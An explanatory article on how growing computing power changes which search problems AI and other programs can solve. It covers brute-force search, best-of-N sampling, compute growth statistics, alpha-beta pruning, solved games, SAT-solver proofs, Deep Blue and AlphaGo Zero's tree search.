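# How more computing power changes the search problems AI systems can solve

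## Search, learning and the growth of computing power

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating possible solutions and testing them. A chess program searches when it plays out sequences of moves and compares the resulting positions. A language model, which is a program trained to produce text, becomes part of a search when it writes fifty versions of a piece of software and a second program tests each one. Search is about as old as artificial intelligence, and its results depend heavily on computing power because a faster machine can try more candidates in the same time.

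Computing power also affects search indirectly, through training, the calculation that sets a model's internal numbers (its weights). Developers use a great deal of computing power for training, and a better-trained model proposes better candidates from the start. Which problems become solvable as computing power grows depends on both search and training, and on how developers divide computing power between them.

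### The parts of a search problem

A search problem has four parts. The candidate space is the set of possible solutions that the search could in principle examine. The generator proposes candidates from that space, and it may be a rule that lists them in order, a procedure that makes random changes, or a trained model. The evaluator scores the candidates or accepts or rejects them, and it may be a proof checker, a software test, a simulator, or a trained model. The budget is the computation available for generating and evaluating candidates.

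A password of exactly eight lowercase letters has 26^8 possible values, or about 209 billion. The generator counts from "aaaaaaaa" to "zzzzzzzz", and the evaluator compares each guess with the stored password and always correctly reports whether they match. A machine that tests a billion guesses a second would cover the whole space in about 209 seconds, though real rates vary enormously with how a system stores its passwords. Searching for 21 seconds gives a one-in-ten chance of success, and doubling the time doubles the chance, because the order of the guesses is unrelated to where the password lies.

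Changing one part of a search problem can greatly change how long the search takes. If each check takes a tenth of a second instead of a billionth, the same 209 billion guesses take about 660 years, even though the candidate space and the generator stay the same.

### Search and learning

Search uses computation to solve the problem at hand. When the machine finds the password, the 209 billion comparisons it made do not help it find the next one. Learning uses computation to change the generator or the evaluator, which also helps with later problems. For example, because people do not choose passwords at random, a model trained on leaked passwords will propose "iloveyou" long before "qzxvkjwp".

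Whether the training is worth its cost depends on how often someone uses the result. Suppose the trained generator finds half of all passwords within its first second, and the machine falls back on plain counting for the rest. The average time per password drops from about 104 seconds to about 53. If training took an hour on the same machine, it pays for itself after roughly seventy passwords, and for anyone who wants only one it is a waste of an hour. Researchers call the first kind of spending training compute and the second, the computation that goes into one particular problem after training, inference compute. (Some systems blur the line by training on the very problem they are searching.)

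The simplest system that uses both search and learning is best-of-N. A trained model draws N candidates independently, the evaluator scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The learning happened when developers trained the model, and the search consists of the N draws. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during the search, so the first ninety-nine failures do not improve the hundredth candidate.

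More training can substitute for more search, and vice versa. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. If further training raises the success rate to one in twenty, twenty attempts give about the same chance. Every later problem of that difficulty then needs a fifth as many attempts, a reduction the developer has to weigh against the computing power used for the training. The comparison also assumes an evaluator that can recognize a correct answer, as a password check does. Many problems have no such evaluator.

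### Sutton's claim

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, did much to popularize the pairing of search with learning. It argues that AI researchers habitually plan as though the computation available to them were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems, which helps only for a while. As computation gets cheaper, other researchers overtake them with general methods that use more of it. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

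His evidence comes from the history of chess, Go and speech recognition. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. Go programs succeeded twenty years later by combining search with an estimate of which side was winning, which they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from data beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved the results.

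Sutton's history includes no comparison of search and learning on the same budget. Nor does he say at what point either method stops helping, though both certainly have such a point. Training on other passwords does not help a system guess one drawn at random, because it has no pattern. If that password is also twenty letters long, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 630 billion years. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked, roughly, which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to hold, and what people should do about the others.

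Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested non-expert outsider, questions the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods ultimately win. It could mean five years or a hundred, and a researcher choosing a method today needs to know which. He also points out that Deep Blue is a less pure example of a general method than Sutton suggests. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn of its own side, if that pawn was in a position to capture. The Deep Blue team thought this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

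Deep Blue combined an enormous search with a handwritten evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaZero later replaced the handwritten evaluator with one learned from self-play. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. The guess seems right to the extent that self-play needs a great many games to produce a good evaluator, and computation was far scarcer then. His other counterexample is integer factorization, where better algorithms from human mathematicians have brought more progress than faster chips. Nielsen argues that excluding factorization from AI amounts to defining AI as whatever human understanding has trouble with.

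### How fast computing power is growing

Computing power has kept growing, as Sutton's argument requires. The most current figures come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard covering the period to November 2026, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 500 systems that entered service between 2019 and early 2025.

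| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of the largest single data center | about 3.3× (doubling every seven months) | August 2024 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
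| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

The growth in supercomputer performance came equally from the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip, which both grew 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and power needs doubled. In March 2025 the largest system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. It had over fifty times the performance of Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, so the trend is more reliable than any single ranking. By November 2026 the largest system was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates to be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.

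Training compute has grown faster than the machines' computing power because developers also run the machines for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs may soon stop getting longer, because there are economic reasons to think that runs of more than about nine months use hardware poorly. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

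Sutton credited the continuing fall in the cost of a unit of computation, a generalized Moore's law, but this now accounts for less of the growth in training compute than increased spending does. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold improvement in chip performance per dollar gives about 5, the growth rate of training compute. Counted in doublings, about three quarters of the growth comes from companies spending more and one quarter from better value from the chips. This is a rough check, because the periods do not match exactly.

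Spending on computing power cannot grow faster than the economy forever. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing power faster than the world total has grown, which is possible because other organizations still hold much of that total. Once the leading developers hold a large share, their growth will depend much more on how fast the industry makes chips. Growth in the output of new computing power has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

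These figures mostly count raw arithmetic, which is an imperfect guide to how much search the hardware can support, because running a model through a long task also depends on memory and communication between chips. When those are included, the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

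### Why answers get cheaper and records get dearer

The price of a result matters more to a model's users than the number of chips in Memphis. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running language models on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, then fitted the trend in cost for a constant score. Their data runs from April 2024 to November 2025.

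By one estimate, the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best value. The factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. It was 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, but that figure rests on 13 data points and its 90% interval includes a rise in prices. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores but only 1.7-fold at the lowest.

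Not all of this is technical progress. To isolate the technical part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can download and run them. They then divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining factor of about 3 a year came from better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs.

Earlier estimates by Epoch AI had put the annual fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold. Those estimates used the price per token, so they did not account for newer models using more tokens per answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that raw price declines also reflect hardware, pricing decisions and a shift of cost from use to training. Developers train a small model for longer, or on the outputs of a larger one, which makes every later answer cost less.

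Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, because the record score keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next percentage point of performance takes a hundred times as much inference. Setting the new record then costs ten times what the old record cost, even though reaching the old score now costs a tenth of what it did.

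Part of the increase comes from larger models and the rest from longer reasoning, a form of search in which the model works on one problem for more steps. In an extreme case in December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Among the best-value models, progress on the science questions was about half as fast once the team held the cost of the run constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely, had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of use. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, so the range of 3 to 18 shows the direction of the effect but only roughly its size. Still, the difference between this year's top score and last year's usually reflects a change in spending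 as well as a change in model.

### What a larger budget can pay for

A simple sum shows where additional computation can go. Let T be the cost of training, M the number of problems on which people use the trained system, and N the number of candidates per problem. Let g be the cost of generating one candidate and e the cost of evaluating it. The total is then

T + M × N × (g + e).

Raising N allows more candidates, such as two hundred attempts at a software repair instead of twenty. Raising g allows deeper ones, as when a chess program looks twelve moves ahead instead of ten, or a language model reasons for an hour before it answers. Raising e allows a more detailed evaluation, such as a full simulation of an engine part instead of a quick estimate. Raising T allows a better generator, or a better evaluator if that is also a trained model, and the compute per problem falls as M grows.

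The right choice depends on which term is largest. In password guessing, g is close to zero and almost all the computation goes into the checks. When a language model writes short programs, generating them usually takes far more computation than running the tests. The terms also interact, because a better generator needs fewer draws. Researchers have measured this trade-off most carefully in board games. In the simplest case there is no training, so T is zero and all the extra computing power goes into searching more of the candidate space.

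## How far exhaustive search reaches

If a solution is a sequence of d steps with b options at each step, there are b^d possible sequences. The number b is called the branching factor. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so the next four moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, can be played in about 35^4, or 1.5 million, ways. The next six can be played in about 1.8 billion ways.

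A machine that can examine C sequences reaches a depth of log C / log b. If its computing power grows k-fold, the depth becomes

log(kC) / log b = log C / log b + log k / log b.

With k times more computing power, exhaustive search can look log k / log b steps further ahead, where b is the number of options at each step, however deep it already went. In chess, where a position has about 35 legal moves, a thousandfold increase adds log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9 moves, which is slightly less than one more move for each player.

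| Branching factor | Example | Extra steps from 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | true-or-false choices | 10.0 |
| 5.9 | chess with ideal pruning | 3.9 |
| 26 | lowercase letters in a password | 2.1 |
| 35 | chess | 1.9 |
| 361 | the first move in Go | 1.2 |

If hardware improves 2.5-fold a year, as the leading AI supercomputers have, a chess program can search one move deeper about every four years. Lowering the branching factor helps far more. Cutting it from 35 to 6 roughly doubles the search depth on the same machine.

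### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning lowers the branching factor in two-player games without changing the answer. Suppose a program scores positions from White's point of view, so White wants a high score and Black a low one, and White must choose between moves A and B.

1. The program examines every reply to A and finds that Black's best one leaves White with a score of 3. White can now be sure of at least 3.
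2. It turns to B, where the first reply it examines leaves White with a score of 1.
3. B is therefore worth at most 1, because Black can always choose that reply.
4. The program drops B without examining Black's other replies or anything that follows them.

Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. The program carries both numbers down the tree and abandons a branch as soon as its value can no longer fall between them, because the rest of that branch cannot affect the choice of move.

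The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with B and tried the reply that leaves White with 1 last, it would have examined every reply to B. With the worst possible ordering, pruning saves nothing. If the program always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it examines falls from b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2). The exponent halves because proving that White can secure some score requires examining only one good move at each of White's turns, though it requires every reply at each of Black's. Proving that White cannot get more requires every move at White's turns but only one good reply at each of Black's. For eight moves of chess, ideal ordering reduces the number of final positions examined from 2.3 trillion to 3 million.

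The effective branching factor is then the square root of 35, about 5.9, and a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the program search 3.9 moves deeper instead of 1.9. Real programs fall somewhere between the two extremes. They usually guess the move order from a shallow search, which takes little computation and can save much more deeper in the tree.

### Games solved from start to finish

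A game is weakly solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play from the opening position and has a practical method for achieving at least that result. The method must work against any moves the opponent makes, but it need not cover positions that could arise only from mistakes by the player using it.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. One program, described in IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*, started from finished games and worked backward, recording a win, loss or draw for every position with ten pieces or fewer. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. A search from the opening then only had to reach positions in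 the database. That proof took about 10^14 calculations, according to the website History of Information, or one for every five million positions in the game.

In 1997 Schaeffer suspended work on his team's checkers database until better hardware was available, because the machines lacked the power and memory to go beyond eight pieces. The database for eight pieces or fewer held 444 billion positions. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues report in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* that the team began on nine and ten pieces in November 2001 and had a database of 13 trillion positions by June 2003. The finished ten-piece database held 88 times as many positions as the eight-piece one. Each extra piece therefore multiplied the number of positions by about nine, much as each extra step multiplies the work in a search tree.

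Othello is far larger, with about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. He first listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise ten moves into the game, when 50 squares are still empty. This count treats mirror images and rotations as the same position and leaves out positions with no legal move. An existing Othello program, Edax, spent ten seconds estimating the result of each position, and longer on those that looked close to a draw. Takizawa then used a form of alpha-beta search to pick 2,587 positions that would together prove the opening position is a draw if their estimates were right.

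The square root of 2,958,551 is about 1,720, so the selection was roughly the size that ideal pruning would suggest. (The comparison is loose, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.) Takizawa took each of the 2,587 positions forward to positions with 36 empty squares, again choosing only those the proof needed. Where an exact result contradicted an estimate, he updated the estimates and solved any further positions the proof then required. Edax solved 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, less than one in six billion of all the positions in the game.

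Takizawa measured Edax's speed at about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of a processor core. At that speed, the whole proof would have taken one three-gigahertz core roughly 1,300 years. The ten-second estimates that guided the proof took just under one core-year.

Much of the work went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. A strong player would stop analyzing there, but a proof has to cover these positions too because the estimate might be wrong, and Edax took a long time to solve some of them. Takizawa suspects that Edax's scoring rule makes large errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. He names chess as a possible next target, although he thinks it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

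### How a SAT solver rules out regions it never visits

Many problems outside games can be written as a long list of yes-or-no choices that must satisfy a set of conditions. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Each choice is a variable that can be true or false, and each condition is a clause, such as "x is true or y is false". With n variables, there are 2^n possible combinations of values. A SAT solver either finds one that satisfies every clause or proves that none exists.

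A small problem in *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) shows how a solver avoids trying every possibility. The task is to color each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no equation a + b = c, where a and b may be equal, has all its numbers in one color. There are 32 possible colorings.

1. Color 1 red. This loses nothing, since the colors are interchangeable.
2. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
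3. Because 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
4. Because 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue.
5. If 5 is red, then 1 + 4 = 5 is all red. If 5 is blue, then 2 + 3 = 5 is all blue.

No coloring works, and the proof required no guessing. The chain of forced choices is called unit propagation. Whenever a clause has only one way left to be true, the solver fills it in. Treating the colors as interchangeable halved the work here. Five colors can be permuted in 120 ways, so a solver that ignores the symmetry may do the same work up to 120 times.

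Harder problems require guesses. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which earlier choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If the combination involves ten variables, the clause rules out one in 1,024 of all candidates, including many the solver has never checked. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning. The clauses apply only to the current problem, so the method differs from training a model for later problems.

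For the hardest problems, researchers use cube-and-conquer, which splits a problem into many smaller ones. Before each split, the solver tests variables by setting each to true and then to false, and measures how much the formula simplifies. It splits on the variable that simplifies the formula most in both cases, and passes the pieces to a clause-learning solver once they look easy enough. Splitting can save time even on a single core. On one piece of the five-color problem, Heule found that a few splits increased the total running time but many more made it much shorter, with the shortest time at around 10,000 pieces.

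### Two mathematical proofs by SAT solver

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a division exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7825 ways to divide the numbers 1 to 7,825 into two groups, a figure with more than 2,300 digits.

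The team first removed every number that could not affect the answer, leaving 3,745 variables. It split the problem into a million pieces and solved them on 800 cores in about two days, using some 35,000 hours of processor time. The team had estimated that the solver's standard rule for choosing where to split would require 300,000 hours, so adjusting the rule to suit the problem saved as much time as running it on a machine more than eight times faster.

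Part of the reason for the impossibility can be explained briefly. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so adding 7,825 to either group would complete a triple. A computer is needed to show that every valid division must place those four numbers this way.

The Schur number five problem asks how far the whole numbers, starting from 1, can be colored with five colors so that no a + b = c has all its numbers in the same color. Heule showed that this is possible up to 160 but not up to 161. Standard solvers had no realistic chance of proving this, and his early experiments with better ones suggested that it would take many decades of processor time. The breakthrough was again a better rule for choosing where to split the problem. Heule split it into 10.3 million pieces,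 and the computation took just over 14 years of processor time, or less than three days on his cluster.

| Problem | Candidate space | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | about 10^14 calculations, plus a database of 39 trillion positions | draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 positions | 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched | draw |
| Pythagorean triples | 2^7825 (about 10^2355) divisions | 35,000 processor-hours | impossible at 7,825 |
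| Schur number five | 5^161 (about 10^112) colorings | about 123,000 processor-hours | impossible at 161 |

The size of the candidate space is a poor guide to difficulty. Of the two SAT problems, the triples problem has by far the larger space, yet it took less than a third of the processor time. Difficulty depends on how many other choices each choice forces, and in the triples problem each choice forces many.

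Nearly all the computation goes into proving that no solution exists. A solver can find a valid coloring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute if the first few numbers are restricted in a helpful way. Anyone can check that coloring quickly, but the proof that 161 is impossible fills two petabytes. Producing and checking that proof in a form suitable for a formally verified program took another 36 years of processor time. The triples proof is almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check that took 508 processor-days to rebuild that proof, 871 to convert it and 2,608 to verify it. The reader still has to trust the short program that translates the mathematical question into clauses, which is 19 lines long in the triples case.

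The six-color problem is still too large for exhaustive search. By 2000, mathematicians knew of a six-color solution for the numbers up to 536, and *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) raised the figure to 537. Nobody knows whether a solution exists for the numbers up to 538. To prove that none does, a solver would have to rule out 6^538 colorings, a number with 419 digits. Researchers have begun to pair SAT solvers with language models that write search programs, as in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026).

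### Old solvers on new machines

Better splitting rules and faster processors both contributed to these proofs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the two kinds of progress in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, on a 2019 computer with Intel Xeon processors, and new solvers, from 2016 to 2019, on a computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by the three solvers in each group.

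| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did somewhat better than old software on the new machine. But the two combinations tie at 124 problems when counting those solved by at least one of the three solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

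New hardware alone adds 27 solved problems and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138, as the bottom right-hand corner of the table shows. The two kinds of progress seem to multiply each other's effect, although counts of solved problems are a crude scale, since many problems may lie just beyond the time limit. Some of the new solvers may also depend on modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three on the old one.

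Some old solvers gain much more than others from twenty years of faster chips. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76. The team also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods. His clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. His basic version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s, which guesses and backtracks but learns no clauses, went from six to four, although it solved 45 on the new machine when a second program simplified the problems first.

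Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. They chose problems that were neither hopeless for the old solvers nor trivial for the new ones, and another set might give a different result. They also left out solvers that use many processors at once, because the old hardware could not run them properly. The results therefore understate how much hardware has improved since 1999, as much of that improvement has come from adding processors.

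### Deep Blue and search to a fixed depth

Nobody has solved chess, so a chess program has to stop its search somewhere and score the positions it reaches. Alan Turing's procedure, from around 1950, looked two moves ahead and took 15 to 30 minutes per move by hand. A computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds. By the formula above, that speed-up of at least 180,000 times would let a search without pruning look only about 3.4 moves further ahead.

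Deep Blue was the high point of this approach. Slides from the Hot Chips conference describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 specialized chess chips. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the 480 chips together had a theoretical speed of about a billion. The complete system reached about a fifth of that. Some loss is expected because alpha-beta pruning is hard to divide among processors. The program uses bounds from branches it has already finished to skip others, so processors that start at the same time have less information for pruning.

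At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in three minutes. That is enough to see about 7 moves ahead with no pruning, or about 13 with ideal pruning. The designers built the handwritten evaluator into the chips, and including every consideration found in chess books mattered more to them than the chip's speed. Hsu thought a newer manufacturing process and a redesign could raise the speed to about 30 million positions a second per chip, which might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

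Deeper search helps because a handwritten rule for scoring positions makes mistakes that looking a few more moves ahead would expose. A position may score well for White, who has just won a knight, even though Black can trap the queen three moves later. A better evaluator also catches such errors, but more careful evaluation takes longer and leaves less time to search deeper. Programs balance the two differently, and those with learned evaluators spend more of their computation evaluating each position.

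### What tenfold more computing power has bought

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the return on computing power over several decades. For chess they collected programs from 1957 to 2019. Until 2006 they relied on games against people, and after that on the computer world championship, because the programs had become too strong for human opponents. They did the same for Go and for three fields of economic importance: weather forecasting, predicting the shapes of proteins, and drilling for oil. In each field they fitted a straight line of the form

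performance = constant + gain × log10(computing power).

The gain is the improvement that goes with ten times as much computing power. The fit also gives the share of the variation in performance that computing power accounts for, which is the paper's headline figure of 49 to 94%.

| Field | Data points | Improvement with 10 times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Same share, using changes between data points |
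|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | error smaller by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein shapes | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 33 | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

A player rated 242 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the points in a match. When the Deep Blue team planned its hardware, it had made a similar estimate of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed.

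In all five fields, steady improvement went with exponential growth in computing power. In chess, this is because each extra move of depth multiplies the computation needed. With ideal pruning, ten times the computing power lets a program search about 1.3 moves deeper. If each extra move adds the same number of rating points, about 190 on these figures, the rating rises linearly while the computation grows exponentially. Weather forecasting follows the same pattern for a different reason. A forecast divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their length in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. A thousandfold increase in computation therefore makes the blocks ten times finer in each direction, and goes with an improvement of only about one degree.

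Each added unit of computing power brings a much smaller gain as programs get faster. Going from one million to ten million positions a second brings about 242 points, as does going from 100 million to a billion, but the later step takes a hundred times as much additional computing power. The straight line also cannot continue forever, because a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from a faster machine. A gradual flattening could easily go unnoticed in these data, since the 31 chess programs typically lie about 180 points from the line.

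### Correlation and cause in the historical record

Hardware and software improved together over these decades, so a regression on computing power alone attributes to hardware whatever the two trends share. The 88% for chess therefore does not mean that better programs contributed only 12%. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a single 100-megahertz processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, which Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach. Their measure of computing power in chess also partly reflects software, because the number of positions a program examines per second depends on how its programmers wrote the evaluator.

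One standard test for a spurious link between two rising trends compares the changes from one data point to the next. The last column of the table gives the results. In chess the gain falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power accounts for only 3% of the variation. The result for Go weakens less, with a gain of 209 points. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day forecast still shows a statistically significant effect. The high figure for proteins is based on four changes. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is too strict, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That is plausible, but it means the yearly data cannot show how much of the improvement came from the machine.

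The oil result is the weakest. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. If each tenfold increase raised the drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, the rate should have risen by well over 200 points, which is impossible. The figure makes sense only alongside a second estimate, that with the same computing power, the success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. The researchers also planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable.

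The paper's main argument that more computing power causes better results rests on evidence outside its regressions. Engineers in these fields run experiments. The American weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves before it asks for a faster computer. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, presumably because they had reason to expect improvement. The paper's most direct evidence comes from Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein shapes on volunteers' computers. Its researchers kept the method fixed and generated more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times the computation raised scores by 3% on the hardest proteins, 8% on those of medium difficulty and 6% on the easiest.

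I think computing power almost certainly caused much of the progress. The historical record gives a useful estimate of how much progress accompanied a given increase in computing power while hardware and software were improving together.

The historical data cannot show how much faster machines alone, or better programs alone, would have improved on the results of 1957. That would take an experiment that varies the two separately, as the one with the SAT solvers did. The Go data are harder still to interpret because they include AlphaGo and its successors, which ran on far more hardware than earlier programs but also judged positions with evaluators trained on millions of games. The gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power therefore combines the effects of deeper search and better evaluation.

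## Learned guidance for tree search, and what training can replace

Alpha-beta pruning skips a move only when the move provably cannot affect the choice, so a program that guesses can skip far more. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became the first to beat a world champion at Go, guessed with neural networks, which are functions whose weights come from training. Guessing which moves are good lowers the branching factor, and guessing who will win lets the program stop searching a line of play long before the game ends. Since either guess may be wrong, the program has to use some of its search to check them.

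### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search explores promising moves deeply and the rest very little. Early versions judged a position by playing the game out from there with quick, simple moves and noting who won. This method brought Go programs to strong amateur level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the simpler form of learned guidance used in AlphaGo Zero, where a single network evaluates any position and returns both a probability for each move and a value between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (that player will win).

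The search consists of many short rounds, called simulations, with three steps each:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network once on that position and stores the probabilities and the value.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value.

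When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The score in step 1 comes from a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees":

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N is its number of visits. The total counts visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The part after Q is a bonus for moves with a high probability or relatively few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase.

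Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The next simulation goes to B. If the average values stay as they are, B will receive about 820 of the first 1,000 visits, even though the network gave A twice the probability.

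How soon the search tries a move depends on the probability the network gives it. In the same example, an untried move has an average value of zero by convention, so its bonus alone must exceed the best competing score, say 0.2. That takes 400 simulations if the network gives the move a probability of 0.01, and 40,000 if the probability is 0.001. A tenfold lower probability requires a hundred times as many simulations because the bonus grows only with the square root of the number of visits. The candidate space still contains every legal move, but in practice a short search won't try a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

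### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own searches

A search usually ends with better move choices than the network started with. AlphaGo Zero's training exploits this difference.

1. The network starts with random weights.
2. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move.
3. For every position, the program records the share of visits each move received and who went on to win.
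4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move toward the visit shares and its value moves toward the actual result.
5. If the new network beats the old one in more than 55% of 400 games, it takes over the production of games.

Step 4 minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the network's value, π the visit shares and p the network's probabilities. The last term, in which c is a different constant from the one in PUCT, keeps the weights θ small. A network that has absorbed one round of searches gives the next round a better starting point, so the same 1,600 simulations find better moves than before. The results of finished games keep the process honest, since the rules of Go decide the winner whatever the network thinks. During these games the program also mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current position,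 so that moves the network has written off get an occasional trial.

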